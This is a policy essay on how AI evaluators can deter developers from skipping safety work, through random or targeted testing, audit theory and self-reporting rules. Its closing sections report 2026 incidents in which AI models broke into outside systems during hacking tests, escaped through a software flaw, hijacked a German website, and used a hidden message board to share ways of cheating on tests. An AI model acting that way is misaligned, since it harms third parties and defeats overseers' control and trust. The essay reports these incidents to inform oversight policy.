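The UK institute's 17-day loss of early access to American models in autumn 2026 was a little like the move from Little Rock to Dallas, in that scrutiny fell suddenly for reasons unrelated to the companies' own safety work. But the banks' extra risk-taking built up over two years, and 17 days is less than the time between most major releases. Kelly notes that Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on 22 September, two days before the news broke, so they had probably finished most of the safety work on those models before anything changed. The US government was also asking to test the models itself, so total scrutiny may not have fallen much.

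For a useful comparison, researchers would need a record of the safety work each developer planned and completed for every release, made before the developer knew whether evaluators would test that release. They could then check whether developers skipped less work when a test was more likely. The savings banks had to file detailed accounts every few months, so Kandrac and Schlusche could measure their risk-taking more than thirty years later. Frontier developers have no comparable duty to report the safety work they skip.

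## Should scarce tests be random or targeted?

Evaluators with enough tests to reach the deterrence threshold for every developer can deter them all by choosing whom to test in a simple lottery. Evaluators with fewer tests will usually deter more corner-cutting by concentrating them on some developers and announcing which ones, although the others can then cut corners with little risk of being caught. Evaluators also want to find dangerous flaws and learn how common they are, which may call for a different choice of tests.

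### What each method does well

If evaluators choose what to test at random, developers can't tell which models will go untested, so they can't safely skimp on any of them. If evaluators instead followed a fixed rule, such as testing only each company's largest model, developers would learn the rule and save money on the smaller ones. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2022) notes that random audits work better than predictable ones when monitoring is expensive and people can hide what they do. It also warns against judging an enforcement scheme by its early results, because people need time to find ways around it.

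Random testing also lets evaluators estimate how common corner-cutting is. Suppose evaluators run 12 random tests in a year and three find a cut corner. A test catches only half of cut corners, so the best estimate is that developers cut corners on half of the occasions when they could be tested. With so few tests, the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 100%. Four years of similar results would narrow the range to 27–79%, but the industry might change a lot in that time.

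Random selection also has a political advantage. With only six developers, an official who chooses which models to test will hear from lobbyists for all six. A lottery leaves no choice for them to influence, and a developer whose model is drawn can't easily claim that the evaluators are biased.

Targeted testing, or choosing what to test by signs of risk or past conduct, finds more corner-cutting per test than random testing. Suppose developers cut corners in 24 of the 120 test opportunities, and a test detects this half the time. Twelve random tests would reach two or three of the 24 cases and detect about one. If warning signs let evaluators narrow the search to 40 opportunities that include 20 of the 24 cases, 12 tests would reach about six and detect about three.

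*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) analyses an inspector who wants both to motivate a firm and to learn about the quality of its work. Unpredictable inspections are suited to motivating the firm, while regular reviews are suited to learning about quality. An evaluator that mainly wants up-to-date knowledge of what models can do therefore has a reason to test on a schedule, even though developers can prepare for the tests.

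### Cutoff rules

Tax authorities often decide whom to audit based on what people report. In 1985 the economists Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde compared random audits with a cutoff rule, under which the authority audits everyone who reports less than a certain income and nobody who reports more. Suppose the cutoff is $40,000. Someone who earns $30,000 tells the truth, because an audit would expose a lower figure and a higher one would mean paying extra tax. Someone who earns $70,000 reports exactly $40,000, the lowest figure that avoids an audit, and pays no tax on the rest. Reinganum and Wilde found that a cutoff rule raises at least as much money as purely random audits, net of audit costs.

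Under this rule, the authority awkwardly ends up auditing poor people while rich people cheat. Everyone it audits is honest, so it has to keep paying for audits that it knows will find nothing.

A cutoff rule would work badly for AI testing. A taxpayer who reports $40,000 of income owes tax on $40,000, which is why people with low incomes don't report that much. If evaluators tested only releases with less than 500 hours of reported safety work, every developer would claim 500 hours, because the claim would take no money or effort. The cutoff would have to be based on something that is hard to fake or that an outsider can confirm.

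Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a more general problem in which people may lie to get a larger payment, such as a welfare benefit. The auditor announces the chance of an audit for each possible claim. The average profit from a false claim is then:

payment − (audit probability × penalty)

People lie if the most profitable false claim brings more than the honest payment they would otherwise get. To hold the profit from every false claim down to some level *u*, the auditor sets:

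audit probability = (payment − *u*) ÷ penalty

Larger claims therefore get more audits. If false claims pay $10 or $40 and the penalty is $100, limiting the expected profit to $5 requires auditing 5% of the $10 claims and 35% of the $40 claims.

The same reasoning applies when developers gain more from cutting corners in some risk areas than in others. Suppose the gains in five areas are $20, $30, $40, $50 and $60 million. The deterrence thresholds then run from 0.2 to 0.6. Spreading 48 tests evenly gives each area a test probability of 0.4, which deters corner-cutting in only three of them. If evaluators instead set the test probability in each area at its own threshold, the same 48 tests deter corner-cutting in all five.

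*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) reaches a similar result for a hospital whose employees might snoop on patients' records. The auditor can check only one record, so it publishes the odds of checking each and then picks one at random. The odds are highest for the most tempting records and may be zero for the least tempting.

Das and colleagues also consider whether auditors should wait to see everyone's claims before setting the odds. Under their assumptions, waiting has no advantage, so auditors could use fixed odds, which are easier to announce and defend. But they assume that no single person's claim affects the overall pattern. Each frontier developer in the running example makes a sixth of all releases, so their result may not hold for AI.

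### Thirty-six tests for 120 opportunities

Suppose all corners are again equally tempting, with a threshold of 0.4, and evaluators can run only 36 tests a year. Spread evenly, these give a test probability of 0.3. A developer that cuts a corner gains $40 million and loses an average of $30 million, so the tests deter nobody and all six developers cut every corner. The tests find 18 of the 120 problems.

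The evaluators could instead announce in January that they will run eight tests on each of four named developers and two on each of the others. Each developer has 20 test opportunities, so the four named developers face a 0.4 probability of being tested at each one, and they comply. The other two face a probability of 0.1 and keep cutting corners. The number of cut corners falls from 120 to 40 with the same number of tests.

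This works only if the evaluators announce the names. If they draw four names and keep them secret, each developer has a two-thirds chance of a testing rate of 0.4 and a one-third chance of a rate of 0.1, which averages 0.3. All six then cut corners, at least until they can guess from how often they have been tested whether they are on the list.

| Testing plan | Corners cut | Found by tests | Not found |
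|---|---|---|---|
| 36 tests, spread evenly | 120 | 18 | 102 |
| 36 tests, mostly on four named developers | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| 36 tests, mostly on four secretly chosen developers | 120 | 18 | 102 |
| 48 tests, spread evenly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The even spread finds nine times as many cut corners as the plan with four named developers, but it also leaves almost three times as many undiscovered. A government that judged its evaluators by how many cut corners they found would prefer the even spread.

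Lando and Shavell (2002) made the general argument for this kind of concentration in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*. They suggested that a tax authority might do well to audit people whose names begin with A–M more often than those whose names begin with N–Z, even if both groups cheat equally often. The choice of group can be arbitrary because the benefit comes from auditing some people often enough to deter them, instead of auditing everybody too rarely to deter anyone.

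*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) gives a simpler example. Half of a population of 100 would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, so all 50 potential criminals commit crimes. If the police announce that they will check all 50 people with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, only the 25 potential criminals with blue eyes commit crimes.

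Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police never need to divide people into more than two groups, however much people differ in their temptation to offend. Where extra checks reduce crime only a little at first and a lot later, the police can prevent more crime by giving one group a low probability of being checked and the other a high one. Where the first few checks reduce crime the most, splitting people into groups makes things worse, and the best plan is to treat everyone alike.

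Eeckhout and colleagues also studied a real scheme of this kind in the Belgian province of East Flanders, where police announce some of their speed checks in advance, giving the road and the approximate time. They used records of 6.5 million cars from 2000 to 2003 to compare drivers on announced roads with drivers elsewhere. They estimated that extra speed checks would save lives worth roughly what those checks cost, so the police were doing about the right number.

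### What the two neglected developers do

The two developers that the evaluators mostly ignore each make an average of $30 million from every corner they cut, or $600 million over the year's 20 opportunities. If the 36 tests were spread evenly, they would each make $200 million. Each of the named developers goes from making $200 million to making nothing.

The four named developers would have good reason to complain, and competition could also make it harder for them to comply. Suppose early launches by the two neglected developers raise the named developers' gain from cutting a corner to $50 million. Their threshold would rise to 0.5, and deterring all four would take 40 tests. The evaluators have 36, so they would have to drop one of the four, which would put more pressure on the remaining three.

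Evaluators could draw new names every year so that no developer escapes permanently. Each developer would be on the list about two years in three. But a developer that learned in January that it was off the list for the year could bring forward its riskiest release. Eeckhout and colleagues' argument depends on people being unable to move between groups, and a company can partly do this by changing its release dates. To limit this, evaluators could ask for release schedules before they draw the names, and announce the names before the main safety work begins.

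If evaluators announced which risk areas they would test, rather than which developers, they would treat the companies equally. But every developer would then know where it could save money without being caught, and developers across the industry would neglect the same areas. If evaluators announced that they would ignore biological risks for a year, the public could reasonably object even if developers cut fewer corners overall.

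### When some developers are easier to deter

The benefit of arbitrary concentration depends heavily on all six developers having the same threshold. Suppose their thresholds run from 0.1 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1. If evaluators spread 36 tests evenly, each developer is tested with probability 0.3 and three comply. If evaluators don't know which developer has which threshold, they can be sure of deterring a named developer only by testing it with probability 0.6, which takes 12 tests. The 36 tests are therefore enough to deter three named developers, the same number as even testing.

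Knowing the thresholds makes a much bigger difference. Evaluators could then give each developer just enough tests to deter it, starting with those that need the fewest. The first five would need 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 tests, or 30 in total. Only the developer with the most to gain would remain undeterred, because it would need 12 tests and only six would be left. For evaluators with few tests, some effort to understand each company's commercial pressures may help more than several extra tests.

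An evaluator that targeted the worst offender might use its few tests on a developer they won't deter. *Predictive Policing*, a theoretical paper, explains how better predictions of who will commit crimes can lead to more crime. Police with these predictions tend to search the people most likely to offend, but some of those people will offend whatever the police do. Searching people who could still change their minds would deter more crime.

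The same could happen with AI. Suppose one developer gains $120 million from each corner it cuts, so its threshold is 1.2 and no amount of testing deters it. The others have the usual threshold of 0.4. If evaluators use 20 of their 36 tests on the developer they can't deter, they find ten problems there and have enough tests left to deter two of the others, which leaves 70 problems undiscovered. If they instead name four of the others and split the four spare tests between the remaining developers, only 38 problems stay undiscovered. The first plan would still be better if the models from the developer they can't deter were far more dangerous than everyone else's.

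### Heavier testing after a violation

Evaluators can also target tests based on past conduct. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why American firms mostly obeyed pollution rules although inspections were rare and fines were small. In his model, inspectors seldom visit an ordinary group of firms and often visit a strict group. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to the strict group and can return once inspectors find it complying.

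In the running example, suppose the test probability is 0.1 in the ordinary group and 0.3 in the strict group. Both are below 0.4, so neither would deter anyone if it applied permanently. In the ordinary group, a developer cuts every corner and makes an average of $30 million each time. Cutting corners in the strict group would make it only $10 million each time on average. It would also lower the developer's chance of returning to the ordinary group at each opportunity from 0.3 to 0.15, because any test clears a developer that complies, but half of the tests catch one that cuts the corner.

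Returning to the ordinary group is worth about $86 million to a developer in the strict group. A developer in the ordinary group makes $30 million more per opportunity than one that complies in the strict group. This advantage lasts until the developer in the ordinary group is caught, which has a 0.05 chance of happening at each opportunity, or the one in the strict group returns, which has a 0.3 chance. On average it lasts 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.9 opportunities. A developer that cuts a corner in the strict group makes $10 million but gives up 0.15 × $86 million, or about $13 million, so it is better off complying.

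Economists call this effect enforcement leverage, because the prospect of lighter scrutiny adds to the penalty. It achieves little in this example, because a developer spends about a seventh of its time in the strict group and cuts corners the rest of the time. The scheme uses about 15 tests a year to secure compliance in 17 of the 120 opportunities, whereas 16 tests on two named developers would secure it in 40. Evaluators could raise compliance by making developers pass several tests before leaving the strict group, but that would require more tests.

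Harrington's approach is easier to defend than an arbitrary list of names, because developers get extra tests as a result of their own conduct. The US Environmental Protection Agency does something similar with air pollution. It labels the worst repeat offenders "high-priority violators", and they get more inspections and larger fines.

Skipped safety work is a better trigger for moving a developer to the strict group than a flaw that careful work could have missed. Even careful developers' models have flaws, so if any flaw were enough, all six developers would soon be in the strict group.

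Lemos and Stein's *Strategic Enforcement* proposes pursuing only the worst violators at any given time. Each violator then has a reason to behave slightly better than the worst one, which could set off a series of improvements. With six developers, evaluators might promise to test every release from whichever company did worst the previous year. Developers would need to believe the ranking, though, and companies that know each other well might find it easier to keep their safety equally poor than to compete to improve it.

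### Random inspections of factories in Gujarat

The best field evidence on random inspections comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment run with the state's pollution regulator, which roughly doubled its inspections of 480 randomly chosen plants and treated another 480 as usual. The regulator also had to assign the extra inspections at random, instead of sending inspectors where it thought best. The plants that received the extra inspections complied only slightly more than the others.

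The regulator had been targeting its ordinary inspections heavily. Half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The extra inspections therefore went mostly to plants it had not been worried about. They found many more plants somewhat above the legal limit, but no more with readings of five or ten times the limit.

The regulator in the Indian experiment punished only extreme polluters. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that an average plant would escape a penalty even if inspectors came every day. The sanction for such a plant was close to zero, so no inspection rate could have deterred it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against random testing where regulators also punish ordinary violations.

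Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They simulated this with a model fitted to their experiment, because the regulator didn't get to direct the extra inspections itself. In a supplement, they rule out the possibility that the extra inspections had a weak effect because officials were more lenient towards the plants that received them. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which group a plant belonged to. The researchers also sent some plants a letter reminding them of the pollution limits, but it had no significant effect.

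The Gujarat regulator targeted its inspections well despite knowing little about each plant. It had to judge a year's pollution from a couple of visits of about half an hour each. AI evaluators could know their few companies much better, which strengthens the case for letting them choose which developers to test. But if they penalised only extreme failures, as the regulator did, a developer with ordinary failings would have little to fear from either random or targeted tests.

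### Choosing which American workplaces to inspect

A US programme combined targeting with random selection. Between 1999 and 2014, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made an annual list of about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates and another of about 7,000 with the next highest. Local offices that couldn't inspect a whole list used a computer to choose workplaces from it at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, compared the randomly chosen workplaces with the others on the same lists. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

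The researchers then used machine learning to simulate other ways of choosing which workplaces to inspect. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections were expected to prevent the most. It would have done almost as well by inspecting those with the most predicted injuries. OSHA's lists relied on injury rates from two years earlier. The researchers explain in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) that a workplace with a bad record may no longer be especially dangerous, and may not improve after an inspection.

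These gains are simulated, and AI evaluators couldn't copy the method directly. Johnson and colleagues had a randomised sample of more than 16,000 cases, which counted some workplaces more than once because they appeared on several years' lists. Evaluators who test a few dozen models a year have far too few results to train such a system, but they can still consider where a test would change the most. A test may do more good at a developer with a mediocre record whose engineers fix whatever evaluators find than at one that has a terrible record and ignores the results.

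Workplaces just above the cutoff for an inspection list were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected within two years than those just below it. In an online appendix, Johnson and colleagues looked at workplaces near the cutoff that inspectors never reached and found no sign that the extra risk had made them safer, which at first sight seems to count against deterrence. Their most precise estimate rules out a fall in serious injuries of more than about 5%.

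However, OSHA didn't tell workplaces that they were on a list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoffs usually changed every year. Managers had almost no way of knowing that their risk had risen, so it isn't surprising that they did nothing about it. This fits the theory of concentrated testing, in which a secret list deters nobody. There was no sign that workplaces manipulated their figures to stay below the cutoff, but this is only mildly reassuring because frontier developers, unlike these managers, would probably find out what rule their evaluators were using.

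Targeting tests based on what companies report about themselves can also select the wrong companies. The Center for Progressive Reform published a complaint that OSHA's reliance on injury rates sent inspectors to many firms that recorded their injuries honestly and obeyed the rules, while missing firms that hid injuries or had just been lucky. OSHA partly guarded against this by adding to its inspection list some workplaces that reported very few injuries or didn't answer its survey. It also audited a random sample of injury records and found little misreporting. AI evaluators could similarly reserve a few tests for developers that report no problems.

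### How random tax audits improve targeting

Tax agencies use random audits to improve their targeted ones. The US Internal Revenue Service thoroughly audits a small random sample of tax returns and uses the results to build formulas that flag other suspicious returns. If it learned only from targeted audits, it would keep finding the kinds of cheating it already looked for and would know little about other kinds.

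AI evaluators could easily make this mistake. Suppose a quarter of tests in every risk area find a problem, but evaluators run 20 tests on hacking and only four on biology because hacking tests are easier to automate. They find five problems in hacking and one in biology. If they assign next year's tests according to the number of problems found, they will keep neglecting biology, even though tests there find problems just as often. Assigning a few tests by lottery across all five areas would gradually correct this.

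Random audits have also helped researchers examine racial bias in tax enforcement. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the Internal Revenue Service audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The agency doesn't record race, so they inferred it from names and addresses. The random audits showed that differences in unpaid tax didn't explain the gap. Much of it arose among people who claimed a tax credit for low-income workers. The agency had focused more on finding wrongly claimed credits, which it can check cheaply by post, than on the total tax people owed.

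This result came largely from choosing a target that was easy to measure, and nobody had to intend it. Evaluators who ranked AI developers by the number of flaws found per day of testing might similarly burden the companies whose models are easiest to examine, such as those that give the deepest access. Developers would then have a reason to give evaluators less access.

### Combining the methods

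A sensible plan might be to test every release in the most serious risk area, choose other tests at random, and run more tests on developers that evaluators have caught cutting corners. If biology is the most serious area, testing it on all 24 releases takes 24 tests. Running each of the other 96 possible tests with a probability of 0.4 adds about 39, for a total of about 63.

Evaluators with only 36 tests could not deter corner-cutting in every area. After testing biology, they would have 12 left. Spreading these at random over the 96 opportunities in the other four areas would give each a 0.125 probability of being tested, which is too low to deter any developer. The evaluators could instead announce a lottery for hacking alone, with a 0.4 probability of testing each opportunity. This would take ten tests, and they could use the last two at random in the other three areas to learn what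 they are missing. Developers would then comply in biology and hacking but cut corners 72 times in the other three areas. Naming four developers would reduce that number to 40.

Checking every release for biological dangers could be worth accepting 32 more cut corners. Ten tests would be enough to deter corner-cutting in biology, but they would miss honest mistakes in the other 14 releases, and a single model that helps someone start an epidemic could do more harm than many lesser failures. The case for testing every release is much weaker in risk areas where a developer can repair the damage after release.

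Evaluators need a separate reserve for the extra tests that follow a violation. Suppose that evaluators with 63 tests catch one developer and double its lottery probability to 0.8 for a year. Its 16 lottery opportunities now take about 13 tests instead of six or seven. If the evaluators take the extra tests from the same pool, the probability for the other five developers falls from 0.4 to about 0.32, and all five start cutting corners. A reserve of seven tests would avoid this, and in a year with no violations evaluators could use it on the releases that worried them most.

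Where access is voluntary, a developer can also refuse a test after being randomly selected. Evaluators could reduce this problem by asking each developer to agree in advance to every test it is selected for that year, and by publishing the name of any company that later refuses.

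## When does a developer gain by reporting its own safety problems?

A developer gains by reporting a safety problem when it could expect to lose at least as much by keeping quiet. Self-reporting means telling an authority about a failure before the authority finds it. It can help evaluators cover more problems with a small number of tests, because they don't have to search for a problem the developer has already described. AI developers have a mixed record so far. In summer 2026 Anthropic volunteered that its models had broken into three organisations' systems, while journalists and outside researchers revealed similar incidents at Meta and OpenAI.

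### The price of a confession

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, imagine an authority that charges a fixed penalty, *r*, to anyone who confesses, and doesn't examine them. Anyone who stays silent risks an examination and the full sanction. If tests sometimes miss a problem, the average loss from silence is *p* × *d* × *S*, so a developer reports when:

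*r* ≤ *p* × *d* × *S*

In the running example, at a test probability of 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.4 × 0.5 × $200 million, or $40 million. A developer that has cut a corner reports it if reporting costs $40 million or less. Setting the cost of reporting at $40 million doesn't weaken deterrence, because the developer loses that much on average whether or not it reports.

Suppose developers cut corners at 20 of the 120 test opportunities, where their gain is unusually large, and report all 20. Evaluators then need 40 tests to keep the test probability at 0.4 for the other 100 opportunities, instead of 48 tests for all 120. They also learn about all 20 problems, while testing alone would have found about four. Reports save more tests when each test is less likely to find a problem. If a test found only a quarter of problems, the deterrence threshold would be 0.8, and the 20 reports would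 save 16 tests instead of eight.

The economist Arun Malik, who studied self-reported pollution independently in 1993, pointed out that the authority inspects less often but has to punish more often. In this example it would impose 20 penalties instead of about four, which could be expensive if developers fought each one in court.

Self-reporting can't make up for a shortage of tests. If evaluators run 36 tests and the test probability is 0.3, silence costs a developer only $30 million on average, so the penalty for reporting can be no higher than $30 million if developers are to report. That is less than the $40 million they gain by cutting a corner. All six developers would cut every corner, report it and keep $10 million each time. Evaluators would at least know about all 120 problems instead of finding 18, and could press for repairs.

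The reporting penalty includes all the harm a report does to the developer, such as repair costs, delay and bad publicity. If the developer would lose $50 million in sales when news of a report got out, it would stay silent at a test probability of 0.4 even if it paid no fine for reporting. An authority may therefore attract more reports by keeping them confidential than by reducing fines.

### Late and partial confessions

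Offenders often learn more about their risk of being caught after the offence. *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting* analyses offenders who receive this information privately and then decide whether to confess. In AI testing, the most useful information for a developer would be whether evaluators had picked its release for testing.

If developers can pay $40 million to report a problem even after the lottery, a developer that has cut a corner will wait for the draw. Its release has a 0.4 probability of being picked, in which case the developer reports to avoid an average loss of $100 million. Otherwise it doesn't report and pays nothing. Its average loss is therefore 0.4 × $40 million, or $16 million, which makes cutting the corner profitable. Evaluators can prevent this by closing the reporting period before the lottery.

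A developer might also report a minor problem to hide a serious one. Suppose reporting a minor problem costs $10 million and reporting a serious one costs $40 million. If any report brought exemption from testing, a developer with a serious problem would report a minor one and save $30 million. Now suppose the authority raises the total charge to $200 million if a test exposes the lie, which is $190 million more than the developer paid for the minor report. If a test finds the serious problem half the time, evaluators must test releases with a reported minor problem with a probability of at least 30 ÷ (0.5 × 190), or about 0.32, to make lying unprofitable. A report of a minor problem should therefore reduce the probability of testing only slightly, from 0.4 to 0.32.

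### Why a developer might stop looking

A developer can report only the problems it knows about. If finding a problem leads to a penalty, the developer may prefer not to look. The economists Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico analysed this danger in 2000 for companies that check their own compliance with environmental rules.

Suppose a released model has a 30% chance of having a serious flaw. Its developer can find out by running a $3 million test, and repairing the flaw would cost $10 million. If the developer doesn't run the test, evaluators have a 20% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. The table compares the developer's average costs under different rules.

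| Penalty for a flaw the developer finds and reports | Total loss if evaluators find a flaw the developer never looked for | Average cost of looking | Average cost of not looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $20 million | $18 million | $1.2 million |
| None | $20 million | $6 million | $1.2 million |
| None | $200 million | $6 million | $12 million |

Waiving the penalty for reported flaws makes looking for them cheaper, but the developer still saves money by not looking. It looks only under the rules in the last row, where not knowing about a flaw doesn't excuse the developer. Pfaff and Sanchirico similarly found that the usual remedies were inadequate and that fines should depend on how hard a company had looked for problems. Regulators often can't observe this directly, so they suggested using signs such as whether the company disclosed the violation and what it did to correct it.

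American AI laws could create the same problem. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if a duty to report applies only when a company assesses a risk, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. They recommend setting minimum requirements, and suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports so that no company is worse off for assessing its risks more thoroughly than a rival.

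California's law partly has this weakness, because a developer that carries out fewer assessments has less to report. Developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using a model inside the company, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A developer's published safety framework must cover these risks too, but the developer writes the framework itself.

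### Confessions by polluters, cartels and pilots

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived or reduced the punitive part of fines for companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. The agency can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rules. On similar terms, a developer in the running example that reported its own safety problem would pay $40 million. It would have a reason to report the problem at a test probability of 0.4, but not at 0.3.

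In 2008 Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to use this policy to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both findings fit the reporting condition, since enforcement makes staying silent look riskier and immunity reduces the penalty a facility can expect for reporting. In a later study, Toffel and Short found that facilities that reported violations later complied better and were inspected less. However, the facilities chose whether to report, so some of them may have already been improving.

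The policy has been less successful at uncovering serious violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico found in 2004 that companies mostly confessed to minor ones, many of them failures to file reports or keep records. AI developers would probably do the same, because admitting to a late document has few consequences, while admitting to a skipped round of biology tests might delay a product.

Competition authorities have had more success with price-fixing cartels. In 1993 the US Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation started. The economist Nathan Miller estimated in 2009 that the new policy reduced cartel formation by 59% and increased the detection rate by 62%. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so Miller inferred these figures from the number of cartels discovered, which rose when the policy began and later fell below its earlier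 level. The estimates depend on his model of how cartels behave.

Cartel members have a particular reason to confess, because another member could confess first and leave them to face prosecution. A developer that cuts corners on its own has no partner who could report it, but its employees and contractors may know what it did. Immunity could encourage the developer to report the problem before they do.

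Safety reporting in aviation relies on confidentiality. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports of safety problems from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It removes their names before sharing the information with the aviation regulator. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or the suspension of their licence, even if the regulator learns about it another way. The system has received more than two million reports and has alerted the authorities to many hazards. Its contribution to safety is hard to measure because aviation has improved in many other ways and there is no comparable group of pilots without such a system.

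NASA's protection for pilots who report safety problems doesn't cover deliberate violations, so it is a better model for reporting honest mistakes in AI than for reporting deliberate shortcuts. Anonymity would also be harder to maintain in AI. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides one person among hundreds of thousands, but with only six developers, a description of the model might identify the company. Developers might still be more willing to report problems to a separate body that can't fine them.

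### What the law requires AI developers to report

Developers already have some legal duties to report serious incidents, with different deadlines.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code, depending on the harm | In force |

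California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident the same way. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

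A skipped safety check fits none of these categories of reportable incident. A developer that promised a full round of biological tests but ran only half of it would have no incident to report unless something then went wrong. The reporting rules in the state laws therefore cover little of the corner-cutting that evaluators want to deter, although California separately requires developers to follow their published frameworks.

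The reports can be very short. The text of SB 53 published by CounselStack requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests. This confidentiality should make developers more willing to report, but it also prevents customers and other developers from learning about a problem.

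The penalty for staying silent is also small. If California had a 20% chance of discovering an unreported incident and always imposed its maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine would be $200,000. Almost any bad publicity from a report would cost a frontier developer more than that. A company might still report because its lawyers insist, or because it expects the state's attorney general to investigate.

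There appears to be no public count of reports under any of these laws. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. At a hearing in August 2026, state legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the news site Mission Local. An absence of reports would be hard to interpret anyway, because the definition is so narrow that developers may have had nothing to report.

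### Who revealed the break-ins of 2026?

In 2026 AI models from three developers broke into outside systems during tests of their hacking abilities. The incidents became public in different ways.

| Incident | Who made it public first | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face | Hugging Face, on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible | Identified the models as its own on 21 July |
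| Anthropic models broke into three organisations' systems | Anthropic, on 30 July | Volunteered the information |
| A Meta model broke into another company's systems | The Information, on 5 August | Confirmed the report |
| OpenAI agents took over a German website | Outside researchers and Reuters, on 4 September | Acknowledged it afterwards |

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, of which Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000. OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had noticed unusual activity, but that Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack when the two companies made contact. Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) puts five days between Hugging Face's containment of the attack and OpenAI's discovery of the connection.

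OpenAI's confession was still useful. Kaplow and Shavell note that when an authority knows about a harm but not who caused it, a confession can end the investigation. They recommend a larger reduction in the penalty when the authority has little evidence. It is unclear whether Hugging Face would have traced the attack to OpenAI without the confession, so it is hard to judge how much OpenAI would have risked by staying silent.

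A week later, OpenAI added that its models had used exposed passwords or similar credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. The same day, an executive told Reuters that one of the victims was a customer of the technology company Modal Labs, according to a report collected by the AI Incident Database.

Anthropic is the clearest case of self-reporting. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement. It started the review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day and began notifying the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and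 ran.

Anthropic may have had little to lose by reporting the incidents. Its test contractor, Irregular, also knew about them, and OpenAI's announcement had made outsiders more likely to ask questions. Anthropic's failures also looked less serious than OpenAI's, a comparison Anthropic drew itself. Its models had used an internet connection left open by mistake, while OpenAI's had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape.

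Irregular, a contractor that Anthropic also used, ran the test in which Meta's model breached another company. Reuters' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing, The Information reports* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* credits Meta with revealing the incident, but The Information had learned of it from people familiar with the matter. Anthropic's disclosure had drawn attention to Irregular, which may have made Meta's incident easier to discover.

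OpenAI agents turned a German website into a message board for other AI agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Reuters relied on new research and two people familiar with the incident. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had stayed quiet about the incident for weeks.

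A developer that invites outside investigators can still decide which of its failures they see. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack, but Mission Local reports that it limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July. That period excluded May, when OpenAI had detected irregular activity and the German incident took place. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

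Companies were slow to report some problems because they didn't know what their models had done. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that models were using a secret internal message board to share ideas for cheating on tests. Better monitoring would have let the company report the problem sooner, but it would also have given it more embarrassing facts to disclose.

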